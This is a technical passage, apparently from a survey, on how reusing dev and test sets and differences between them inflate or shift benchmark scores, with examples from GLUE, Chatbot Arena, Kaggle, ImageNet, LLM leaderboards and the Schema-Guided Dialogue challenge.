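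They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. Three are GLUE tasks: RTE (does one sentence follow from another?), MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) and CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?). The other two are MNIST-1D, a small artificial benchmark, and CIFAR-10, a collection of labelled photographs. For each benchmark, they used eight network designs, with 30 runs per design. In each run, they trained 30 models, each with a random combination of settings such as learning rate and number of epochs. From those 30, they picked the model with the highest dev score and the model with the highest test score, and recorded how much better the second did on the test set.

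On the three GLUE tasks, choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.20 to 2.81 points, averaged over the runs for each design. These figures also measure the ordinary dev-test gap, which an honest builder would see, provided that the two sets are the same size and come from the same source. The argument takes three steps:

1. The measured gain is the test score of the test-chosen winner minus the test score of the dev-chosen winner.
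2. If nothing distinguishes the two sets except their names, then swapping the names changes nothing on average. The test score of the test-chosen winner therefore has the same average as the dev score of the dev-chosen winner.
3. Substituting one for the other, the average gain equals the dev score of the dev-chosen winner minus its test score, which is the dev-test gap.

The condition holds here. According to the paper's appendix on data splitting, Fregonara and colleagues pooled the public examples of each task and drew the training set from the pool at random with replacement, which leaves about 37% of the examples unused. They randomly split these leftovers into equal dev and test sets. All 30 models in a run trained on the same data, so neither set influenced them more than the other. The equality holds only on average. In a single run, the dev-test gap can be negative, but the gain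 cannot.

The table compares the measured gains with the gains the formula gives for 30 independent, equally good versions. The formula uses the average accuracy of the eight designs on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Examples in each set | Formula, independent versions | Average measured gain | Range over eight designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 4.23 | 1.80 | 1.26 to 2.81 |
| MRPC | 750 | 2.75 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
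| CoLA | 1,763 | 1.84 | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

The gains shrink as the dev sets grow, as the formula predicts, but they are only a quarter to a half of the predicted size. A correlation of about 0.8 to 0.9 between the versions' scores would explain the shortfall. Some of it must also come from poor settings, which had no chance of winning and so left fewer real competitors. A builder who tunes this way on a dev set of several hundred examples should expect the dev score to be one to two points too high.

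Fregonara and colleagues also checked whether the gain was more than luck by scoring the CIFAR-10 winners on 2,000 new photographs that other researchers had collected to match the originals. The test-chosen winners lost the advantage they had on the original test set, averaging 86.12% against 86.16% for the dev-chosen winners.

Tuning on the test set hardly changed the ranking of the designs, because it raised all their scores by similar amounts. The ranking stayed the same on RTE, CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D. On MRPC and CoLA, one neighbouring pair swapped places in each, and the two designs' scores differed by less than the normal variation between runs.

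Those rankings average 30 runs for each design, while a real leaderboard usually has one entry per system. In single runs, switching from dev to test tuning reordered 2.0 to 3.6 of the 28 possible pairs on the GLUE tasks. Two dev-tuned runs with different data splits disagreed on 4.0 to 7.2 pairs, so chance changed the ranking more than test-set tuning did.

This reassurance applies only if everyone tunes in the same way. When only one design's settings were chosen on the test set, that design often moved up the ranking. Five of the eight designs on RTE, five on MRPC and four on CoLA overtook at least one rival this way. Fregonara and colleagues stress that the gain was usually smaller than the variation between runs, but that variation averages out over repeated runs, while selection consistently biases scores upward.

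They also tried only random search, which chooses each combination of settings independently of earlier results, so we can learn little from their figures about builders who study each score before deciding what to try next.

### When the search ends with a worse setting

An inflated dev score doesn't necessarily lead to a worse system, because if luck inflates every version's score by the same amount, the builder still picks the best one. The greater danger is that the search replaces a good setting with a worse one that was luckier on the dev set.

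Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning in terms of the current leader, which is the setting with the best dev score so far in a search. Overtuning is the amount by which the current leader's test result is worse than the best test result of any earlier leader. For example, if the first setting has a test error of 20%, a later leader reaches 16%, and the search ends with a leader at 17%, the overtuning is one point. Relative to the four points that the search had gained at its best, it is 0.25. If the search had ended at 21%, the relative figure would be 1.25, and the builder would have done better to keep the first setting.

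They reanalysed seven earlier studies, mostly of tabular data, whose published records include the dev and test results of every setting. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the gain to it. In about 10%, the loss exceeded the gain, so the chosen setting was worse on test data than the first or default one. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no setting that led on dev data improved the test result by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the relative measure is unreliable when the possible gain is that small.

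One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some and over 15% ended worse than they began. To find out why the studies differed, Schneider and colleagues examined 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each, on datasets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds of overtuning by nearly half. Longer searches raised the odds, but the increase levelled off, much as m(k) does.

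A builder can also measure dev performance by dividing the data into five parts, holding out each in turn, averaging the results, and repeating with new divisions. Doing this five times, instead of scoring on a single held-out fifth, cut the odds of overtuning by more than a third. The learning method had a larger effect than either data size or the way of measuring dev performance. A simple linear method overtuned least, and more flexible methods overtuned much more often. Text benchmarks may behave differently from these small tables, but the dependence on data size agrees with the formula and with the results on GLUE.

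### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The same arithmetic applies when companies test several versions of an AI model and publish only the best score. On the website Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The statistical Bradley-Terry model turns these votes into a score for each AI model, on a scale like chess ratings. A lead of 100 points over another model means winning about 64% of the votes between them.

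Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. They traced 7 unreleased models on the main leaderboard to Amazon, 10 to Google and 27 to Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories. The site let developers see the private scores and did not require them to publish every version they had tested.

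Singh and colleagues simulated a family of model versions with an average score of 1200. They report that testing 20 versions raises the best score by about 50 points, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions. They also ran a real trial, entering two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

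The site's operators disputed the size of the effect. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts it at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the larger figure depended on a spread of scores that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation fails to separate picking a lucky version from finding one that is actually better, which is part of a benchmark's job.

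A direct calculation supports the operators' figure for luck. After n votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score on this scale has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. Multiplying 6.3 points by m(50), which is 2.25, gives an inflation of about 14 points for the best of 50 equally good versions. For Meta's 27 versions, the inflation is about 13 points. Either would move a model up a few places in a crowded part of the ranking.

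The simulated gain of 50 points implies that the 20 versions' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Sampling error after 3,000 votes is only 6.3 points, so nearly all of that spread would have to come from real differences between versions. By the formula for the real share of a lead, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck.

LMArena's answer to the trial with identical copies is weaker. It correctly pointed out that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the 17-point difference is within the expected noise. Two identical models with these intervals would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer who publishes only the higher of the two scores gains about 6 points on average from this noise, and the published interval does not allow for that.

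The remaining dispute is more about fairness than measurement. A developer that tests 27 versions can release the one Arena's users like best, while a developer that tests one has to accept the score it gets. LMArena replied that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that larger companies submit more because they build more. Singh and colleagues concluded that only some developers knew about the option, because they found no academic entries.

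Votes cast after a model's release serve as a test set, because the developer chose the version without seeing them. LMArena announced that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several versions privately. It marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until the model has "enough" new votes, without giving a number.

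The bias fades more slowly if the site keeps counting the old votes. Pooling 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 from after it would reduce a bias of 11 points to about 7. Using only the new votes would remove the bias at once but give a larger standard error.

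## Does years of reuse wear out a benchmark?

The formula for the best of k versions assumes that a builder decides on all k before seeing any score. Most builders instead score a version, keep what helped and design the next one based on the result. Each new version then depends a little on the chance features of the dev set, and so do the systems of other teams that copy a winning design from a paper. This accumulated bias is called adaptive overfitting. In theory it can far exceed the few points that come from picking a version that scored well by chance.

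Hiding a benchmark's answers doesn't prevent reuse from wearing it out, because every score carries some information about the answers. For example, a builder could submit any list of answers to a hidden test of 100 yes/no questions and get 54%, then change only the answer to question 1 and submit again. If the score rises to 55%, the new answer is right, and if it falls to 53%, the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the builder learns every answer after 101 submissions without reading any of the questions.

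Organisers can block this trick by rounding the scores or capping submissions. Rounding doesn't stop a cruder attack that needs only random guesses.

### Turning random guesses into a high score

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe the attack for a yes/no task. It has three steps:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Discard every list that scores below 50%.
3. Answer each question the way most of the remaining lists do, and submit the result.

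Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 questions. A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 0.79 points, and the lists that survive step 2 average about 50.6%. No single list is useful, but each surviving list is right slightly more often than wrong. Because their mistakes are unrelated, combining the lists by vote largely cancels the mistakes and adds up the small advantages.

If a majority vote combines m lists, each right with probability 0.5 + δ, the share of correct votes on a question has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√m, so δ equals 2δ√m standard deviations. With 1,000 submissions, about 500 lists are kept and δ is 0.0063, or 0.28 standard deviations. A normal variable falls no more than 0.28 standard deviations below its mean 61% of the time, so the combined list scores about 61%.

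The table compares this with simply keeping the best single list. All the lists, including the combined one, would score 50% on new questions.

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81% |

Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000, and the attacker didn't need to know which ones. The combined list scored well above 50% on the leaderboard but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000 labels. Their proof holds as long as reported scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 1.6 points here, so rounding to the nearest whole point doesn't prevent the attack.

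The discarded lists are also useful, because a list that scores 49.4% would score 50.6% if the attacker reversed every answer. Combining all 1,000 lists, with the discarded ones reversed, would raise the score from 61% to about 66%.

### Fixed and adaptive systems

For k systems that builders fix in advance, the largest error in any of their scores is of the order

√(log k / n)

where n is the number of questions. This is the selection effect again, since m(k) grows roughly like the square root of log k. When builders may choose systems in light of earlier scores, the error can reach the order

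√(k / n)

Going from 1,000 systems to a million raises the first error by about 40% and the second more than thirtyfold. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) express the same contrast as the number of questions needed to keep the error below a given size. That number must grow with the logarithm of k if the systems are fixed, but in proportion to k if they are adaptive and the organisers report plain averages. With adaptive systems and plain averages, reusing one test set is therefore, in the worst case, hardly better than collecting fresh questions for every system.

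A single adaptive step is enough to cause this. In the majority-vote attack, the attacker can write all the random lists beforehand, and only the final list depends on the scores.

Dwork and colleagues also found that if organisers add a little random noise to each score they report, the number of questions needs to grow only with about the square root of k. The noise limits how much any one question can influence what builders see.

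### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is based on the observation that a leaderboard only needs to show the best result so far, not an accurate score for every submission. Their rule, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the builder's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. It also rounds published scores to the nearest multiple of the margin. Suppose the margin is one point and a builder's previous best is 80%. If the builder's new system scores 80.6%, the builder still sees 80%. If the next system scores 81.4%, the builder sees 81%.

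With a margin of one point, the published score can improve at most about 100 times, however many systems the builder submits. Between improvements the builder learns only that the last attempt was not clearly better. This limits the number of histories a builder could see, and so the number of systems those histories could lead to. Blum and Hardt count those systems and treat them all as if they had been fixed in advance. The error of the published best is then at most of the order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). This bound hardly depends on k, but halving it takes about eight times as many questions, compared with four times for an ordinary standard error.

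The Ladder leaves a majority-vote attacker with very little to combine. If someone submits 1,000 unrelated random lists, only about 7.5 of them set a new record on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), and requiring a margin makes new records rarer still. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the bias under the Ladder was no larger than the best single random list would get by luck.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own scores, and only a few of the top ten entries moved, by one or two places. The teams would apparently have lost little by not seeing small changes in their scores. The contest was an easy case, though, because its scores showed almost no overfitting.

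The rule can permit severe overfitting when the test sample is small, according to *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016). *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions the rule needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, because each account gets its own sequence of improvements.

### Image benchmarks after ten years

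Old benchmarks would be worthless by now if builders behaved like the attacker. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked two of the most heavily used ones, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, both collections of labelled photographs. In most ImageNet papers, researchers tuned their models on the public validation set and also reported scores on it, so it served as both dev set and test set for almost a decade.

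They rebuilt both test sets by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and a similar period. Crowdworkers then picked the images that matched each label, using nearly the same instructions as before. The new sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

Every system scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ranking hardly changed, and later systems lost the least. If reuse had caused the drop, they should have lost the most, because they had more years of tuning behind them. The best CIFAR-10 system fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one based on an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

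The more likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues built two more versions of the ImageNet set from the same pool of candidates, varying only how many crowdworkers had to agree that an image fitted its label. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set when they used the images workers chose most often, and 11.8 points lower when they matched the original rate of agreement as closely as possible. All the images had correct labels, but changing the level of agreement shifted average accuracy by about 14 points.

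This evidence is less conclusive than the slopes make it look. On harder images, a system at 98% tends to lose fewer points than one at 86%, so harder images alone can push the slope above 1. Some overfitting among the leaders could then lower the slope without bringing it below 1. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out that reuse had inflated every system's score by about the same amount. They wrote that testing this would probably take a new test set drawn at random from the same source as the old one.

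### 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle competitions have such a pair of test sets, one public and one private. The organisers mix the two and release the questions without answers. Participants submit predictions for all the questions, but during the competition they see only their score on the public set. Their score on the private set decides the winner. If the questions are divided at random, the two sets differ only by chance, and a public score that is consistently higher than the private one is a sign of overfitting.

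Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle as clear evidence that reuse causes overfitting, pointing to complaints on its forums and to particular contests. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) examined this systematically by comparing the public and private scores of entries in 120 Kaggle classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

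Their most detailed analysis covers the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy. In 33 of them, a straight line fitted to all submissions lay close to the line where public and private scores are equal. This also counts against the possibility, left open by Recht and colleagues, that every public score was inflated by the same amount, since that would have shifted the whole line. The exception was a contest on recognising surfaces from robot data. Its hosts confirmed that they had not divided the questions at random.

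Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues looked separately at the top 10% of submissions by public score. Of the four contests with the most submissions, two showed no visible gap and one had higher private scores. In the fourth, a contest to predict which insurance options customers would buy, public scores exceeded private ones by only about a point after 24,532 submissions. With 59,657 public questions and accuracy around 55%, the standard error of that gap is about 0.24 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance and probably reflects some adaptive overfitting.

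In most of the four contests, a stricter statistical test did find larger gaps between public and private scores than random division would produce, most often among the top submissions and least often among teams' first entries. Adaptive overfitting would produce this pattern, but so, in part, would the selection effect, since the top entries were chosen by public score. The test also treats every submission as independent, although many participants use the same software and make similar mistakes, and in large sets it detects differences too small to matter.

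Most of the contests with large gaps had an identifiable fault. Roelofs and colleagues list one with 400 public and 100 private questions, another with 209 of each, and a third whose several thousand brain recordings came from only seven people. They concluded that differences between sets may be a more pressing problem than reuse, and questioned whether limiting reuse makes results more reliable.

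Kaggle offers somewhat less opportunity to overfit than a typical language benchmark, because participants never see the answers behind the public leaderboard and a contest normally lasts months. Builders who use a published dev set can score unlimited versions for years and read the examples their system got wrong. SQuAD is a better comparison for that situation, and four years of tuning on its public dev answers left no clear sign of overfitting, even when systems were tested on new Wikipedia questions. Dev sets of about a thousand examples, like the one in OR-ShARC, have not had a comparable check.

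### Why ordinary builders overfit so little

The worst-case formula applies to an opponent who tries to extract the answers. Researchers have proposed several reasons why ordinary development overfits so much less.

One reason reuse may inflate scores less is that systems make similar mistakes. As with choosing the best of many runs, this makes the scores differ less by luck, so builders gain less from it.

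Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, found that image classifiers are highly similar, and that this lets a test set be reused for longer, both in theory and in experiments. Real progress is still possible, because two models that agree on 85% of images can differ by up to 15 points in accuracy. Mania and colleagues left open whether the same holds outside image classification, but the small gains from tuning on the test set in the GLUE experiments suggest it may hold for text.

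Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) found theoretically that overfitting through reuse is harder when a task has many answer classes, and Schneider and colleagues describe their results on hyperparameter searches as consistent with this. The majority-vote attack, for example, is weaker on such tasks. With ten possible answers, a random list is right on only a tenth of the questions, so a list that scores slightly above chance gives little information about any one question, and the right answer has to outvote nine others. On 4,000 questions, an attack with 1,000 random lists would raise the combined score by about 11 points on a yes/no task, 5 points with ten possible answers and one point with 100.

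Reading comprehension has this protection because an answer in SQuAD can be almost any stretch of text in the passage. Deciding whether a sentence contains propaganda lacks it, since the only possible answers are yes and no. The propaganda contest had much larger gaps than SQuAD, but its dev set was also much smaller and its articles changed between the two phases, so the comparison can't show how much the number of possible answers matters. The protection also disappears if an attacker can narrow each question to two plausible answers, for instance by taking them from two good systems.

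Blum and Hardt suggest another explanation, that a builder who only checks whether the latest system is well above the previous best is in effect following the Ladder without knowing it. Small changes in score then don't influence what the builder tries next, and the error stays small. Recht and colleagues thought this plausible for image benchmarks, but they could not separate it, using their data, from the explanation that builders only try a limited range of systems. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) propose a related explanation, that successful strategies are simple enough to describe very briefly.

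Many builders react to small changes, for example by using early stopping, which responds to any rise in the dev score. The habit of waiting for clear improvements can therefore explain only part of the stability, and it applies only when there is a single score to improve.

### Benchmarks with several scores

Current benchmarks for language models usually report results on several tasks, and different users care about different tasks. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this weakens the Ladder's protection, because a system can be the best in many ways.

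Their paper gives an example with two tasks and three systems. The first system has error rates of 10% and 90% on the two tasks, the second has 40% on both, and the third has 90% and 10%. If the leaderboard weights the tasks equally, the average error rates are 50%, 40% and 50%, so the third system sets no record and its builder learns nothing. For a user who cares only about the second task, the third system is the best by 30 points. A leaderboard that serves this user as well as those who weight the tasks equally has to reveal the third system's result. With more tasks, far more submissions are the best for some user, and each of these gives builders new information.

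Allouah and Duchi proved how quickly the number of questions needed grows when users may weight the criteria as they like. If the number of criteria is fixed, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions k. Once there are more criteria than a constant times log k, it grows with √k, as fast as if the leaderboard had to score every adaptive submission accurately. It doesn't take many criteria to reach this threshold, since going from 1,000 submissions to a million only doubles it. The requirement is the same even if the leaderboard only names an approximate winner under each weighting, without giving any scores.

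They then attacked saved copies of four public language-model benchmarks: LiveBench, the Open LLM Leaderboard and two versions of HELM. Each submission was a "router" that sent each question to one of two existing models, chosen at random. They trained no new model and could calculate each router's score from published results. After up to 32,768 submissions, a final router sent each question to the model that most of the promising routers had chosen for it. This is the majority-vote attack, with two real models supplying the two possible answers.

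The attack ran under two rules for publishing results. Under the single-score rule, the leaderboard published a result only when a router set a new record for the overall average. Under the multi-criteria rule, it published a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials per benchmark, each time randomly dividing the questions into a set that the attackers could reuse and a held-out set.

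In each trial, Allouah and Duchi took the largest difference between the best published score and the best held-out score. The gaps in the table are the 90th percentile of these differences across trials, in percentage points. A false winner is a final router that ranked first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Gap, single score | Gap, several criteria | False winners, single score | False winners, several criteria |
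|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 3.9 | 6.4 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | | | 4.1 | 8.4 | 48.5% | 95.2% |

Much of the single-score gap is probably sampling error. LiveBench had 204 reused and 408 held-out questions. At 60% accuracy, the gap between the two sets has a standard error of about 4.2 points. A gap arising by chance would be under about 7 points 90% of the time, and the observed gap was 7.2. The same calculation gives 3.0 points for HELM Capabilities and 2.8 for Open LLM, a little below the observed values. The extra gap under the multi-criteria rule is therefore the better measure of the damage from reuse. It is 2.5 to 3.3 points on three benchmarks and 8.5 on Open LLM.

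The mechanism is clearest on HELM Lite. The attackers received almost no feedback under the single-score rule, because the random routers set a record in fewer than one trial in a hundred. Under the multi-criteria rule, the attackers saw the scores of about 13,000 routers per trial. The final router did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial on any benchmark.

Requiring a clear margin of improvement, as the Ladder does, reduced false winners but did not eliminate the difference between using several criteria and using a single score. On HELM Capabilities, when a router had to beat all earlier submissions by more than half a point under some weighting, the rate of false winners was 66.8% with several criteria and 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins reduced the rate further, but very large ones made the published scores less accurate because the leaderboard also withheld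 real improvements.

Allouah and Duchi call this a vulnerability, not a description of how people build models. Their attackers submitted thousands of random routers only to get a high score, while ordinary builders submit far fewer systems, each meant as an improvement. But a published dev set gives builders far more detail than either rule in the experiment, including the result on every example. Nobody yet knows how much overfitting that detail causes. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons led to each new model and check whether its gains hold on fresh questions.

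## What if the development and test sets contain different kinds of examples?

On a benchmark with thousands of examples, choosing the best run adds a point or so to the dev score, and years of reuse have done little visible damage. A gap of ten points or more usually has another cause, often that the two sets contain different kinds of examples. This is the middle term, P(D) − P(T), in Miller and colleagues' three-part sum, and it doesn't shrink as the sets grow.

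Organisers sometimes put certain topics, sources or services only in the test set to find out whether a system can cope with unfamiliar material. Miller and colleagues did the same for SQuAD after its release, using questions about newspaper, Reddit and Amazon text.

Other differences are side effects of a sensible rule. SQuAD assigns each article to a single set, and one set of fewer than 50 articles can easily be harder than another. ROPES, a reading comprehension dataset, uses different annotators for each set so that a system can't score well by learning one writer's habits. Organisers who split by date test systems on examples from a later period, when the world has changed. *Candidate Attended Dialogue State Tracking Using BERT* (Zheng, Salvi and Chan, 2020) gives a small example, in which "two years ago" means 2017 in a conversation from 2019 but 2018 in one from 2020. Some differences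 are accidental, such as NQ-open having one annotator per development question and five per test question.

### Tracking requests across unfamiliar services

Google researchers deliberately made the splits of the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD) different. Virtual assistants such as Siri and Google Assistant have to work with a growing number of outside services, and nobody can collect training conversations for every one. The organisers wrote in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* that researchers had neglected this problem because they lacked datasets on the scale of a real assistant. They based one track of the competition (DSTC8) on SGD. The competition ran in 2019 and ended with a workshop in 2020.

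*Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking Task at DSTC8* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which each service comes with a schema, a machine-readable list of the things a user can ask it to do and the slots it needs filled, with a short plain-English description of each. A bank's schema might include a slot for account type, which must be "checking" or "savings", and a slot for the transfer amount, which can be anything. Two services of the same kind may represent the same request differently. For example, one flight service has a slot for the number of stops, while another has a slot for whether the flight is direct.

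In an example from *Fine-Tuning BERT for Schema-Guided Zero-Shot Dialogue State Tracking* (Ruan, Ling et al., 2020), a user asks for a bus for four people, and the system offers one that leaves at 7 am. The user asks which stations it runs between, then tells the system to book it. The record must now include a departure time of 7 am, although the user never mentioned a time. In another example, a user who has just reserved a rental car in New York turns down a taxi and asks for a bus to get there. The system has to copy New York from the car service's pick-up slot into the bus service's destination slot. If the bus service was not in its training data, the system has to work out from the descriptions alone that the two slots match.

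Li, Xiong and Cao (2020), in *The SPPD System for Schema Guided Dialogue State Tracking Challenge*, found that only about 40% of the free-form values in the record come from the user's latest message. About half come from the system's preceding message, and the rest come from earlier in the conversation, including some from a different service.

The dataset covers 45 services in 20 domains, such as flights, hotels and banking. The 26 services in the training set are called "seen" and the rest "unseen". *Domain-Aware Dialogue State Tracker for Multi-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Balaraman and Magnini, 2020) reports that 8 of the 17 services in the dev set are unseen, compared with 15 of the 21 in the test set. Four of those 15 also appear in the dev set, so 11 appear only in the test set. At least one unseen service appears in 45% of the dev turns and 77% of the test turns.

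The official measure is joint goal accuracy, but the organisers count only the services active at a given turn. They explain that the traditional definition would give scores near zero because there are so many services.

### Dev and test scores in the challenge

Twenty-five teams entered, and their systems' joint goal accuracy averaged 15 points lower on the test set than on the dev set. Rastogi and colleagues suggested that the test set's larger share of turns with unseen services could be the reason.

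The table gives scores for the organisers' baseline and six entries. Balaraman and Magnini built the domain-aware tracker, Zheng and colleagues built CA-DST, Ruan and colleagues built SGP-DST, and Li and colleagues built SPPD. *Goal-Oriented Multi-Task BERT-Based Dialogue State Tracker* (Gulyaev, Elistratova and colleagues, 2020) describes GOLOMB, and *An End-to-End Dialogue State Tracking System with Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) describes the winner. A dash marks a missing figure.

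| System | Dev, all | Dev, seen | Dev, unseen | Test, all | Test, seen | Test, unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official baseline | 41.1 | 54.9 | 24.3 | 25.4 | 41.3 | 20.0 | 15.7 |
| Domain-aware tracker | 50.2 | – | – | 30.3 | – | – | 19.9 |
| GOLOMB | 53.9 | – | – | 46.5 | 52.8 | 44.4 | 7.4 |
| SGP-DST | 80.0 | 88.3 | 69.2 | 72.2 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 7.8 |
| CA-DST | 83.5 | – | – | 69.5 | – | – | 14.0 |
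| SPPD, ensemble | 90.0 | 91.6 | 87.8 | – | – | – | – |
| Winning entry | – | – | – | 86.5 | 92.4 | 84.6 | – |

Two rows combine sources. The baseline's dev scores on seen and unseen services come from Li and colleagues, who re-ran it and got a total of 43.8. The organisers list results by team number, and GOLOMB's scores match those of Team 23.

Li and colleagues published no test score for their ensemble. The organisers could not match every paper to a team, but they identified the winner as another team, and nobody else scored above 77.3. If Li and colleagues submitted the ensemble, it scored at least 12.7 points lower on the test set than on the development set.

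Scores on unseen services largely determined the ranking. Four teams scored above 90 on the seen services in the test set, within 2.4 points of one another. The same four ranged from 61.9 to 84.6 on unseen services, and they finished first, second, fourth and sixth.

### How the mix moves the total

SGP-DST is the best system for studying the gap because Ruan and colleagues published dev and test scores, split by seen and unseen services, for a version trained without any dev conversations. On seen services it scored 88.3 on dev and 88.0 on test. On unseen services it scored 69.2 and 67.0. These drops are only 0.3 and 2.2 points, but the total score fell by 7.8.

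The total is a weighted average. If a share w of the scored examples concerns seen services, and the system scores S on those and U on the rest, then

total = w × S + (1 − w) × U

The published scores imply that w is about 0.565 on the dev set and 0.25 on the test set. Keeping the system's dev accuracies and changing only the mix gives

0.25 × 88.3 + 0.75 × 69.2 = 74.0

The total would therefore have dropped from 80.0 to 74.0 even if accuracy on each group of services had stayed the same. Lower accuracy on unseen services accounts for almost all of the remaining 1.8-point drop.

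The same bookkeeping works for any system with separate scores. Adding D and T to mark dev and test, the gap is

gap = (w_D − w_T)(S_D − U_D) + w_T(S_D − S_T) + (1 − w_T)(U_D − U_T)

where the first term is the effect of the mix, and the other two are the losses on seen and unseen services. The mix costs most when a system is much better on seen services than on unseen ones. A system that handled both equally well would lose nothing from it.

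In *SGD-QA*, Zhang, Noroozi and colleagues (2021) published the necessary scores on single-service conversations for three systems. These were the baseline, their own SGD-QA, and FastSGT, which reads the schema only once, before training starts. About 44% of these conversations on dev and 23% on test used a service seen in training. The parts in the table are rounded and may not add up exactly.

| System | Conversations | Gap | From the mix | From seen services | From unseen services |
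|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGP-DST | All | 7.8 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Official baseline | Single-service | 13.3 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| FastSGT | Single-service | 16.8 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| SGD-QA | Single-service | 10.4 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 5.6 |

The difference in the mix of seen and unseen services accounts for about half to three quarters of each gap between development and test scores. It lowers FastSGT's score the most because FastSGT scored 88.0 on seen services in the development set and only 31.5 on unseen ones.

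### The same service in both sets

Zheng and colleagues wrote that their system, whose score fell from 83.5 to 69.5, might suffer from overfitting. Their scores for each service suggest a more specific explanation. Six services appear in both sets, but the conversations about them differ between the sets.

| Service | In training? | Dev | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm_1 | No | 92.7 | 90.9 |
| Hotels_4 | No | 84.4 | 85.9 |
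| Restaurants_2 | No | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| Services_4 | No | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Travel_1 | Yes | 93.0 | 77.8 |
| Weather_1 | Yes | 92.9 | 91.6 |
| Flights_3 | No | 47.0 | Absent |
| Flights_4 | No | Absent | 32.2 |
| Music_3 | No | Absent | 29.9 |

(Zheng and colleagues mark Weather_1 as unseen, but SGD has only one weather service and it appears in training.)

Scores on five of the six shared services changed by less than two points, and the Hotels_4 score was higher on test. If the builders had fitted their system to particular dev conversations, new conversations about the same services should have lowered these scores. The loss comes mainly from services that the dev set doesn't contain. The 11 services that appear only in the test set have a simple average of 56.6%, compared with 84.4% for the four unseen services that also appear in the dev set.

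Tuning on the dev set may also lead to another kind of overfitting, in which builders favour a design that suits its eight unseen services but does worse on others. One experiment by Zheng and colleagues fits this pattern. They added a term to the training objective that penalises errors about which slots a turn mentions. This raised the dev score from 83.5 to 85.0 but lowered the test score from 69.5 to 65.3, so a builder relying on the dev score would have chosen the worse system.

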